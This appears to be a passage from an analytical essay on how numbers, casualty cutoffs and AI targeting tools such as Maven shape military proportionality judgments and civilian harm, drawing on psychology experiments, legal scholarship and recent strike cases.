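The effect was also larger among people who were more comfortable with numbers. In the national sample, it was about 30 percentage points for a person of average comfort and grew by roughly 10 points for each step up a six-point scale. Actual skill with numbers made no clear difference. Military analysts may be more susceptible than most people, since they are probably comfortable with numbers.

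The *Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"* report that the effect persisted when researchers replaced exact figures with ranges, and when they made people wait ten seconds to encourage careful thought. People also did not infer that a consideration must be important because someone had measured it. In a choice between restaurants, about three quarters of participants said that cost mattered more than travel time, regardless of which was given as a number.

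The extra weight people gave to numbers in these experiments is hard to explain as a reasonable preference for better information, because the words and pictures carried nearly the same information. Outside a laboratory, that preference often makes sense, since a number may reflect more careful measurement than an adjective.

### Large numbers of deaths

Psychologists who study mass killing worry that numbers influence people too little. The Navy Times opinion article *Why did U.S. President Donald Trump recently call off a retaliatory strike* (2019) explains that people care intensely about one life at risk, but that "psychic numbing" sets in as the number of deaths grows, so each further death adds less to how bad the harm feels.

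To illustrate, suppose the felt badness of n deaths is the square root of n. One death would then score 1, nine would score 3 and sixteen would score 4. Going from nine deaths to sixteen would feel no worse than going from none to one, even though it kills seven more people instead of one. At 100,000 deaths, one more would add almost nothing to how bad the total feels.

Slovic, Mertz and colleagues (2020), in *Virtuous violence from the war room to death row*, asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on civilians could save US troops. Approval hardly depended on whether the strike would kill 100,000 civilians or 2 million. Numbing is one possible explanation, but many of the people who approved also thought the strike was ethical and blamed Iran's government for the deaths. Scientific American reports that people who supported punitive policies at home, such as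 the death penalty, were more likely to support a strike. Someone who believes the enemy population deserves punishment may understand that 2 million deaths is far more than 100,000 and still not see the difference as a reason to hold back.

In other experiments, people did respond to the number of deaths. Johns and Davies showed representative samples in the United States and Britain descriptions of Western military action that included information about civilian casualties. In all four experiments, support for using force was lower when the death toll was higher, and the effects were moderate. People therefore don't always ignore death tolls, and numbing may matter mostly when the numbers are enormous or when people feel little sympathy for the dead.

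### When does each effect win?

Quantification fixation and numbing are compatible, because Chang and colleagues varied whether a consideration was expressed as a number, while Slovic and colleagues varied how big the number was. A person could give civilian deaths more weight because someone has counted them, and still react little when the count rises from 1,000 to 2,000. Katherine Milkman, one of Chang's co-authors, similarly says in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Numbers Drive Behavioral Decision Making* that the pull of numbers doesn't contradict the power of a compelling story.

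If ease of comparison is the cause, numbers should influence people more when they can be compared with other numbers than when a single large figure appears alone. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), by Slovic, the former nuclear strike adviser Daniel Post and three colleagues, fits this prediction. In its experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, people who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the expected deaths of US troops rose. People appalled by a strike that would kill thousands of civilians could come to support it as a "lesser evil" when the alternative would kill millions.

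People can also set numbers aside in favor of a consideration that is easier to defend. Navy Times describes a "prominence effect", in which leaders almost always put national security ahead of foreign lives, however many are at stake, because protecting the homeland is easier to justify. The article treats Trump's 2019 decision to call off a strike on Iran as a rare exception. Iran had shot down an unmanned drone, so no American had died, and Trump said he had learned that the strike would kill about 150 people.

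### What this could mean for the commander

None of these experiments tested quantification fixation on officers planning strikes, so we can only infer its effect on them. Suppose the commander can bomb the headquarters at night, when the estimate is three casualties and his staff rate the military effect as "high", or by day, when the estimate is one casualty and the effect is only "moderate". He has a number for the harm and an adjective for the advantage, the same mix of formats as in the promotion experiment. If he behaves like the participants, he will be more likely to choose the daytime attack than if both considerations were in words. The residents would benefit, but his choice would be partly due to the format of the briefing.

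The prediction changes when there is only one plan to approve or refuse. Chang and colleagues tested something similar by showing people a single hotel. Participants were much more willing to book Hotel Luxe when its rating was shown as a number (72.4 percent) than when its price was (40.2 percent), but the format made no clear difference for Hotel Milton. So a number can matter even without an alternative to compare, though the evidence is mixed.

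A commander working under an NCV also sees a cutoff. It is easier to compare an estimate of three with a cutoff of ten than with the value of a headquarters. People who prefer easy comparisons would tend to focus on the cutoff and neglect the headquarters' value. The same estimate would then seem small under a cutoff of ten and large under a cutoff of zero, even though the same people are at risk. This could explain, without assuming callousness, why a member of a drone team said that any number under ten was fine.

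Numbing probably matters less when the estimate is three or four deaths than when it is more than 100 civilian deaths, as officers reportedly expected from some strikes in Gaza. Even those estimates are far lower than the ones in the nuclear scenarios.

The comparison with hotels and employees may not hold for moral choices. Chang and colleagues suggest that people may find it distasteful to use numbers in such choices and rely on the description instead, which would weaken or even reverse the effect. We don't know whether officers who see casualty estimates every week still feel that distaste.

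### Would professionals behave like volunteers?

Most of the participants in these studies were ordinary Americans answering questions online. Green and Chen acknowledge this as the main limit of their experiment, but cite research in which judges were prone to much the same biases as laypeople and financial professionals showed some of them more strongly. In the sentencing experiment, the way information was presented also influenced judges, despite their experience on the bench. But a judge has a professional identity to protect and may resist a tool that a paid volunteer would use. Virginia's judges, for example, kept making exceptions for young defendants for years.

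The closest evidence for the military comes from *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017), which reports survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. Decision makers who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. Critics had long argued the opposite, that numbers would make guesses look scientific and encourage reckless decisions. The result resembles the stricter loan decisions in Green and Chen's experiment, but it doesn't show whether the numbers changed people's beliefs about the risks or the weight they gave them, because people who read "likely" may imagine different probabilities.

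Friedman and colleagues found that people became more overconfident when they had to state their own probability estimates as numbers, especially those who were least accurate. Training may correct this. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a study of about 2,000 national security officials, reports that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. Nobody has shown that such brief training also reduces quantification fixation, which people may not notice in themselves.

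All 21 experiments on quantification fixation come from one team, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. The number and size of the experiments make it unlikely that the basic effect is a fluke, but we can still only guess how strong it is among professionals. Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by giving officers the same strike plans and randomly varying whether the expected casualties, the military advantage, both or neither appear as numbers.

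## Should the weighing itself be put into numbers?

If a casualty cutoff stops a commander from weighing harm against military advantage, how much is lost depends on how well he would have weighed them. The experts in Statman and colleagues' study disagreed so much that a family's safety could depend on which officer was on duty. A fixed ratio of deaths to military value would at least give every family the same protection.

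Few people object to estimating harm. Chapa (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, argues that armed forces have a moral obligation to improve commanders' predictions of the good and harm an action will do. The dispute is about k, the number of deaths that one unit of military value can justify, and about similar weights in court. People can state such weights. In medicine, for example, a patient can decide that a bleed is three times as bad as a stroke. But she is comparing two harms to herself and can change her mind.

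### Lives and military advantage have no common unit

Schmitt and Schauss write in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) that some delegates who negotiated Additional Protocol I in the 1970s objected to its proportionality rule. The rule required commanders to compare civilian harm with military advantage. The two have no common measure, so the delegates feared that almost any claim of military advantage could override the protection of civilians.

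The same point counts against a numerical ratio. To calculate how many deaths a captured bridge is worth, an officer needs a unit that measures both, and there isn't one, so whoever sets k is inventing it. Mercy and public safety seem no easier to measure in the same unit. Sloane (2014), in *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality*, calls the core of the legal test "a directive to weigh incommensurables". Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, declines to offer simple conditions that officers could apply mechanically.

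Sometimes a common unit does exist. According to Wright, the US Army's counterinsurgency manual tells commanders to compare the civilian harm from killing an insurgent with the harm he could do if he escaped. If he would probably kill ten people and the strike would probably kill three, both harms can be counted in lives. Few targets are that simple, and nobody can forecast how many lives destroying one headquarters will save.

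People can also compare things without a common unit. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) points out that no unit measures how much a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement each add to a person's well-being, yet the achievement clearly adds more. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the region's UN war crimes tribunal (ICTY) gave military examples that are just as easy to judge. An army may not bomb a refugee camp whose only military significance is that people there knit socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby.

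Between such extremes, there may be no exact answer. Suppose the commander can bomb the headquarters, with an estimate of twelve casualties, or leave it alone, and after careful thought he can't call either option better. The analyst then finds an aim point that cuts the estimate to eleven. If the two options had been exactly equal, the lower estimate would make bombing better. But he may reasonably remain as unsure as before, which suggests that the options were never equal and that there is no exact number of casualties at which bombing stops being the better choice.

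Philosophers call this the small improvement argument and disagree about what it proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes several positions. Some philosophers think a correct ranking exists but we don't know it. Others think "better" is vague, in the way that "bald" is. Ruth Chang thinks such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

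On any of these views, an honest official could offer at most a range for k. If the defensible values run from 0.5 to 2, and the headquarters has a value of 10, a strike is clearly acceptable below five deaths and clearly excessive above twenty. Between five and twenty, no calculation can settle whether the strike is acceptable. Sloane rejects formulas but also thinks the law must contain outer limits on civilian harm, even if nobody can specify them precisely. Without a common unit, nobody can justifiably claim to have discovered the right ratio, but a government can still set a limit if it admits that the limit is a choice.

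### What can a ratio hide?

Officers who agree on k may still disagree about what to count as harm. ICRC's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* describes a meeting where experts considered a strike that would destroy a family's house after a warning had let the family leave. Some counted the family's displacement as harm, while others counted it only if it would foreseeably lead to death or injury, as it might in freezing weather. Using a casualty estimate of zero as the measure of harm implicitly adopts the second view.

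Even multiplying by a probability can settle a legal question. Schmitt and Schauss write the proportionality test as a formula, in which an attack is unlawful if

the sum of (value of each civilian or civilian object × probability of harming it)

is excessive relative to

value of the intended military effect × probability of achieving it

Suppose an attack has a 60 percent chance of bringing down a wall on four people. If each life counts as one, the formula puts the harm at 2.4. In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, most of the experts rejected discounting harm by its probability. They held that harm is either too speculative to count or counts in full, so here it would be four. If the limit were three, the attack would be allowed under the formula but not under the majority's approach.

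Schmitt and Schauss say they hold the minority view, and they warn that their formula is a way of thinking, not an exercise in arithmetic. But if a programmer built the formula's multiplication into planning software, officers could apply that view to every strike without learning that lawyers disagree about it.

This is a good objection to numbers whose assumptions are hidden, but it is a poor reason to prefer unaided judgment, which usually hides more. When an officer simply declares a strike "not excessive", a reviewer cannot check what he counted or how much weight he gave it.

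### People already make these trade-offs

The case for using numbers starts from the fact that every decision implies a weight. If the headquarters has a value of 10, a commander who would approve four casualties and refuse twelve has a k somewhere between 0.4 and 1.2. If the next day he refuses three casualties for an equally valuable target, he has either noticed a relevant difference or been inconsistent. His superior can ask which of these happened only if someone recorded the comparison.

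Regulators have made such weights explicit for decades. In 2023 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at about $13 million. The figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not what a particular person's life is worth. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death.

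Defenders of cost-benefit analysis, such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argue that without such figures governments spend too much on small risks and neglect large ones. Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated in 1996 that the United States could save about 60,000 more lives a year at no extra cost by moving money to the most cost-effective of 185 life-saving measures. Lisa Heinzerling and Frank Ackerman replied that many of the environmental measures in the data had never taken effect, so there was less waste to eliminate. Their criticism weakens the estimate but supports the argument for explicit numbers, because they could find the flaw only in a published calculation.

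However, the method behind the $13 million figure doesn't transfer to war. It is based on what people will pay to reduce their own risks, or the extra wages they want for accepting them. The families near the headquarters receive nothing for the risk and can't refuse it.

A dispute over police ammunition in Denver in the 1970s is a closer parallel. The police wanted hollow-point bullets to stop suspects more reliably, while opponents feared worse injuries. In *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976), Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman describe asking officials and residents which effects mattered, and separately asking ballistics experts to rate 80 bullets on those effects. They combined the ratings, giving the competing aims equal weight, and found a bullet that stopped suspects better than the one in use and was less likely to cause serious injury. The city council accepted it.

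The psychologist Robyn Dawes, a prominent defender of statistical rules, used the case to argue that simple formulas can help with questions of value as well as prediction. The example is encouraging, but the choice was easy because the new bullet was better on both injuries and stopping power, so nobody had to accept more injuries to get more stopping power. Much of the benefit came from keeping the ballistics experts from deciding what the city should value.

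Wright proposed something similar for war, although he had concluded that nobody can define "excessive". An officer would rate both the military advantage and the civilian harm as marginal, moderate or substantial, and then look up the result. As an example, he suggested that armed forces could define the levels of harm by the number of casualties:

| Military advantage | 0–1 casualties | 2–4 casualties | 5 or more casualties |
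|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Proportionate | Excessive | Clearly excessive |
| Moderate | Proportionate | Proportionate | Excessive |
| Substantial | Clearly proportionate | Proportionate | Disputed |

He imagines 35 enemy soldiers with a tank blocking a bridge in a city. An air strike on them would probably kill or seriously wound four to nine people in the apartment building next door. If the advantage is moderate, the grid classes the strike as proportionate at four casualties and excessive at five. An officer using the grid has to rate the value of the bridge, which the CDM worksheet doesn't require. An officer who wants to strike can call the advantage "substantial", but he has to record that rating. A more serious weakness is that the grid puts five casualties and five hundred in the same column.

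Explicit weights are harder to accept in criminal courts. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. His ratio sets H at 10 and B at 1 in the treatment threshold formula, so a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), the legal scholar Laurence Tribe argued against giving juries a numerical threshold. In his view, a court that tries to avoid every wrongful conviction, knowing it will sometimes fail, treats the defendant differently from one that aims at an acceptable error rate.

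Tribe's objection is stronger when a court speaks to one defendant than when a legislature makes policy for thousands. Virginia's judges were already accepting some extra crime to spare young offenders. Legislators could debate how many extra felonies they would tolerate per hundred people spared, and then tell judges, separately from the risk score, how much leniency youth deserves. Such a rule would make mercy for the young more consistent, but it couldn't cover a reason for mercy that nobody had foreseen.

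The argument from existing trade-offs therefore succeeds for recurring cases that officials can describe in advance. It doesn't establish who may choose the weight, and the people whose lives are at risk in a foreign war have no vote on it.

### Would a better commander be a better answer?

Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan drew a different conclusion from their experiment. *In Bello Proportionality*, which they wrote with Stephen de Wijze, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance, and suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics. Virtue ethics judges an action mainly by what a person of good character would do, and relies less on rules and totals.

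An army could promote officers who look for another way to hit a target even when the estimate of civilian deaths is low, and remove those who treat the estimate as a formality. It could also train commanders to notice when anger after an attack is making them more willing to accept civilian deaths.

Character helps much less once the officer has taken every precaution and must decide whether twelve deaths are too many. Two conscientious officers could still disagree about k, and the legal standard leaves room for the same disagreement. The ICTY committee proposed that a "reasonable military commander" decide the relative values, but it admitted that commanders with different training and combat experience would not always agree in close cases. Bohrer, in *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels*, considers this a deliberate choice of flexibility over consistency.

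Sloane examines a more concrete test that Michael Walzer and Avishai Margalit proposed in 2009. They imagined that the Lebanese militia Hezbollah had captured an Israeli kibbutz and was using civilians there as human shields. The civilians were Israelis in one version, and foreign volunteers, foreign protesters or Lebanese villagers in the others. Walzer and Margalit argued that Israel should accept no more risk to the other groups than to its own citizens. Wright similarly suggests that commanders imagine civilians at risk as people from their home town, or as family and friends.

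The test requires an officer to use the same k for everyone but doesn't specify its value. Sloane objects that the test would let North Korea's government kill many foreign civilians, because that government would readily sacrifice its own. He also thinks that a state may favour its own citizens to some degree, and that no army has ever treated enemy civilians like its own. He argues that NATO would almost certainly have chosen a ground assault over bombing in Kosovo if American and western European civilians had been at risk.

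His last objection is a good reason to doubt that the test is law, but it gives a commander little reason to ignore the test. An officer who realises he would refuse a strike if the residents were his neighbours can see that he is giving the actual residents less weight, and can ask himself whether he has a reason. Virtue ethics is therefore a useful guide to how to decide and whom to put in command. It doesn't replace a limit, because the residents can't inspect the commander's character.

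### Who answers for the number?

People can also use numbers to protect themselves. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials adopt strict quantitative rules mainly when powerful outsiders distrust them. He called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." His main American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies challenged its projects, and the corps responded with increasingly uniform cost-benefit calculations. French state engineers, whose elite status was more secure, could rely more on their own judgment.

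Gersten's account of the NCV fits this pattern, because agreeing on a number in advance would keep the lawyers from objecting. So does Albright's explanation that Kentucky's judges released more people once they could put some of the blame on a recommendation. Porter's history doesn't show that such numbers are bad, though. Distrust of officials is often justified, and a rule that protects honest engineers from their critics also makes it harder for dishonest ones to favour their friends.

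A defender of cutoffs can reply that whoever set the number still made a decision. Under the US system this was normally the President or the Secretary of Defense, who answer to voters or Congress in a way that a brigadier general doesn't. But people can hold them to account for a cutoff only if they know what it is. Britain's NICE published the range it used to judge new treatments, which for years was £20,000 to £30,000 for each additional year of healthy life. In 2015 researchers led by Karl Claxton at the University of York estimated that the health service could gain such a year for about £13,000 elsewhere, so a drug approved near the limit could take more health from other patients than it provided. The NCV was normally secret, so nobody outside the government could test it in this way.

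A commander can't legally use the cutoff as an excuse, because he must still judge whether the harm is excessive, but this duty is seldom enforced. Wright notes that the International Criminal Court can prosecute only when an attacker knew that the harm would be "clearly" excessive. The ICTY committee seems to have applied a similar standard to NATO's attack on a Belgrade television station, which killed between ten and seventeen people. The committee called the casualties high but not clearly disproportionate and recommended no investigation. Most disputed strikes would probably be similarly unclear, so only superiors, legislators and the public would be likely to judge them.

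Wisconsin's highest court tried to stop judges from blaming the score by ruling in Loomis's case that they must give reasons for a sentence that are independent of it. A judge can still find such reasons after the score has influenced her, but an appeal court can examine them. The NCV by itself did not require anyone to give reasons. If three residents of the apartment building die under an NCV of 12, the commander can point to the secretary's cutoff, and the secretary can reply that it only determined who had to approve the strike.

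## What changes when AI supplies the estimate?

The CDM is used to estimate harm after officers and intelligence agencies have proposed a target. An analyst makes the estimate on a worksheet that any colleague can check with a calculator. Newer military systems use AI to find the target, rank it against others and suggest which aircraft should attack it. A commander may therefore depend on one system to learn that a headquarters exists, how important it is and what the options are.

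AI also makes the reasoning harder to inspect. The owner of COMPAS could publish its formula, but an image-recognition model has millions of learned settings, and even its developers usually can't trace why it labelled a particular truck a missile launcher. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can give reasons for a recommendation, but they may not match the process that produced it. Software can also propose targets faster than people can review them, whereas police and prosecutors limit how many defendants reach a judge.

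### From video feed to strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, describes the platform that grew out of the project. In outline, it works like this:

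1. The platform gathers data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition models search the data and put a yellow box around each possible target. People are supposed to check the labels.
3. The user selects a target, and an algorithm ranks the forces that could strike it by time, distance, fuel and similar constraints.
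4. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

Language models added a further layer. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that from late 2024 commanders could use Claude, a model made by the company Anthropic, to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. (The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in a dispute over limits on military use, and has turned to other AI companies.)

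The ranking matters because the CDM has no comparable measure of a target's value. CSIS lists six basic capabilities from Palantir's documents, and none is a casualty estimate, although officers may still run one separately. If the commander sees a target's importance as a rank and the danger to people nearby as a description, quantification fixation could push him towards striking, whereas under the CDM the same fixation would tend to hold him back.

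Supporters argue that the software gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If Maven reversed those shares and nothing else changed, commanders could weigh each strike much more carefully. But armies can also use the saved time to cut staff or attack more targets. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 staff instead of more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. The exercises support the claim about speed, but they don't show that 20 people weighed the harm as carefully as 2,000 had.

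### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which according to CSIS was ten times what had been possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, described the opening as nearly "double the scale" of the one in Iraq in 2003 (Bloomberg Government, *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations*, 2026). After three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day (Al-Monitor, 2026).

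Sources differ slightly on the number of targets. *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) attributes a figure of 13,000 in 38 days to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, and the White House also counted more than 13,000. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) puts the total at 13,500 and cites a Reuters story from March. That story, published by Free Malaysia Today as *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), mentions only "thousands" of strikes, but confirms that Maven was the military's primary AI system during the campaign and can identify targets automatically. None of these sources establishes how many of the targets the AI found and how many planners already had on file. The Pentagon declined to give examples or to comment on how well Maven performed.

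A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked in parallel, and planners had probably prepared much of the first day's list in advance, so people could spend longer than that on each target. If a cell of 20 people, as in the exercises, had handled all 1,000, each working twelve hours, they would have had about 14 minutes of one person's time per target for everything from checking the identification to considering who lived nearby.

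Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House worries that approval could become "a mere formality" if people just rely on the machine, as Klare reports. They could both be right, because a person can have the formal power to decide but no time to use it.

### The school in Minab

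On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and US intelligence records did not show that it had become a school.

Accounts of AI's role in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, changed over the year. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed human mistakes. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Erfan's summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), the investigators cited old intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts (including those to the civilian-protection office) and overreliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site,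 according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In October, David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said he believed a person had made the final decision.

Petraeus's belief and the review's findings can both be true, because overreliance on AI involves a person relying on it. The original error was also possible without AI. An analyst using the 2015 worksheet and the same record would have estimated the harm around a military building and left out the children inside.

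The difference may be how likely anyone was to catch the mistake. Hudson points out that the school had a public website with photographs of its pupils and was visible in satellite images. This was a "broken leg" fact, which would have overturned the recommendation as soon as anyone looked it up. A reviewer with an hour to spend on the target might have found it, but one approving a long list would probably have trusted the record. Investigators could test this by checking how long reviewers spent on the school and how many other targets they rejected that day, but the Pentagon hasn't published either figure.

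### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Israel's military used AI to propose targets on a large scale before the United States did. According to Tech Brew, a former Israeli chief of staff said one system could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously.

The officers Yuval Abraham interviewed in 2024 described a different system, Lavender, which rated how likely individual people were to be militants. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects, and that a check had found it wrong about 10 percent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. If the 10 percent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been marked by mistake, and checking their sex would catch almost none of these errors.

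Israel's military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts differ on what analysts did with the output, and outsiders have no records of review times to settle the question.

The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* argues that AI did not cause the high civilian toll but amplified existing failures. The reported casualty allowances show how that could happen. People set these allowances without needing an algorithm, but an allowance for each strike permits far more harm with 100 new targets a day than when analysts find 50 a year, because officers can use it thousands of times.

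### Did civilian deaths rise in Somalia because of Maven?

Somalia has the longest record of what followed the introduction of AI. The US military introduced Maven's image recognition there in December 2017, at the airbase where its special forces were stationed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars that The Intercept also published, compares US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts used to calculate the third row below.

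| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If strikes had stayed as deadly as before, 153 of them would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths were due to the increase in strikes, and the other 19 or so to strikes becoming deadlier.

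The evidence that strikes became more dangerous is weak. The share rose from one in seven of the earlier strikes (about nine) to one in five of the later ones (about 31). With numbers this small, chance alone could easily produce that difference. A few strikes with many deaths could also move the average.

The rules for strikes also changed in 2017, before Maven arrived, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration relaxed those conditions and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Even without new software, we would expect this change to increase both the number of strikes and the civilian deaths per strike. The relaxed rules also covered the last months of the "before" period, so the two periods don't neatly separate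 the old rules from the new ones either.

The number of strikes in later years seems to have depended more on the rules than on the technology. DeCamp (2026), in *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that the United States carried out a record 124 strikes there in 2025, after Trump had loosened the rules again. That was more than under Presidents Bush, Obama and Biden combined. The military already had Maven under Biden, so the software didn't force it to strike often. Maven may still have made it easier to find enough targets once the rules allowed more strikes.

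The counts are also uncertain. Airwars includes strikes that the US military has never confirmed. The Intercept reported in 2020 that the Airwars database held 204 acknowledged US attacks since 2007, or 280 when unconfirmed ones were included. According to an article in Hiiraan Online, broad criteria help expose covert US strikes but may also count attacks by other forces as American. Some deaths after 2017 are beyond dispute, though. A Pentagon inquiry acknowledged that a 2018 strike had killed a woman and a child (Pulitzer Center, 2023).

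Shabibi finds no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the article lists the changed rules among the other causes. That is a fair reading, but the same data don't show that AI increased harm either. To separate the effect of AI from that of the rules, researchers would need to compare strikes under the same rules with and without Maven's help, but the military keeps secret which strikes used it.

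A military can't find out how accurate an AI tool is unless it knows which strikes used the tool, and it may not always know. In February 2024 the US bombed targets in Iraq, and CENTCOM's chief technology officer said afterwards that Maven had helped to identify them. Airwars identified one of the dead as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. But The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that CENTCOM said it "did not know" what part AI had played in the strikes.

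### How could AI protect civilians?

Stanley's argument for AI is that people and machines make different mistakes, so each can catch the other's. Experience with the older tools partly supports him. The Joint Chiefs of Staff blamed misidentified targets for most collateral damage, and in west Mosul nobody knew that more than 100 people were inside the building. Software that searched recent images, phone signals and public websites for civilians could supply this missing information, which no change to the CDM's formula can provide. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports a similar view from Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties. She thinks AI could help militaries improve their record, provided that people remain accountable.

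CENTCOM seems to have drawn a similar conclusion from Minab. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that CENTCOM tightened its procedures and began to use AI more widely to verify intelligence. Using AI to look for reasons not to strike is more promising than using it only to find targets, because a false alarm then delays a strike instead of causing one.

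The 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha shows what can go wrong when software only detects targets. While US special forces were raiding the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software worked as designed, because it detected a real vehicle but could not identify the people inside. Without it, the three men would probably have driven past unnoticed.

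More accurate targeting can also coincide with more civilian harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that analysts without AI choose 1,000 targets and get 2 percent of them wrong, while analysts with AI choose 10,000 and get 1 percent wrong. The error rate has halved, but the number of wrong targets has risen from 20 to 100. The extra strikes might save lives by ending the war sooner, but *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) describes a war that was still going on almost nine months after it began. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Ranking targets by strategic importance helps a commander choose among them, but he still has to ask whether destroying the ten-thousandth one brings any military advantage.

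### What Congress has proposed

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons was written for machines that select and attack targets themselves, so a system that only advises can fall outside such rules. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Shabibi's article, a treaty that governments were discussing at the United Nations in November 2026 would not cover Maven, because the treaty's definition requires a single system to both select a target and strike it.

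The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would narrow the gap in US policy. Hudson says it would direct the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to any system that materially influences planning, the choice of targets or weapons, or recommendations to attack. Senators have also taken steps to restrict military AI, but *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argues that important gaps remain. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) focuses on what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the safeguards against civilian harm.

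Hudson wants Congress to go further and adopt a "civilian stop rule". If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the Pentagon would have to stop using the system in similar missions until independent reviewers had examined the data and the approvals. It would also have to explain publicly what role the system had played. Hudson borrows the idea from software companies that stop releasing new features when a service fails too often. Like the NCV, the rule is a kind of cutoff, but it has the advantage of depending on harm that has already happened, so nobody can satisfy it by adjusting an estimate. Its weakness is that the military would often judge whether the evidence was credible, and military reviewers have rejected most past reports of civilian casualties. Commanders would also object to losing a system during a war, though they could still use it in other kinds of missions.

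### Do people defer to AI about whom to attack?

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Colin Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 558 participants in total, on how readily people give up their own judgment when a machine disagrees. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them images of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike. Participants then saw a rapid series of aerial pictures, each marked as enemy or civilian. One picture reappeared without its mark, and they had to recall the mark and decide whether to fire a missile.

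A robot then gave random advice. When the advice contradicted them, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. They were right about 70 percent of the time on their own, but only about half the time after the robot's advice. Making the robot look more human increased people's trust only slightly.

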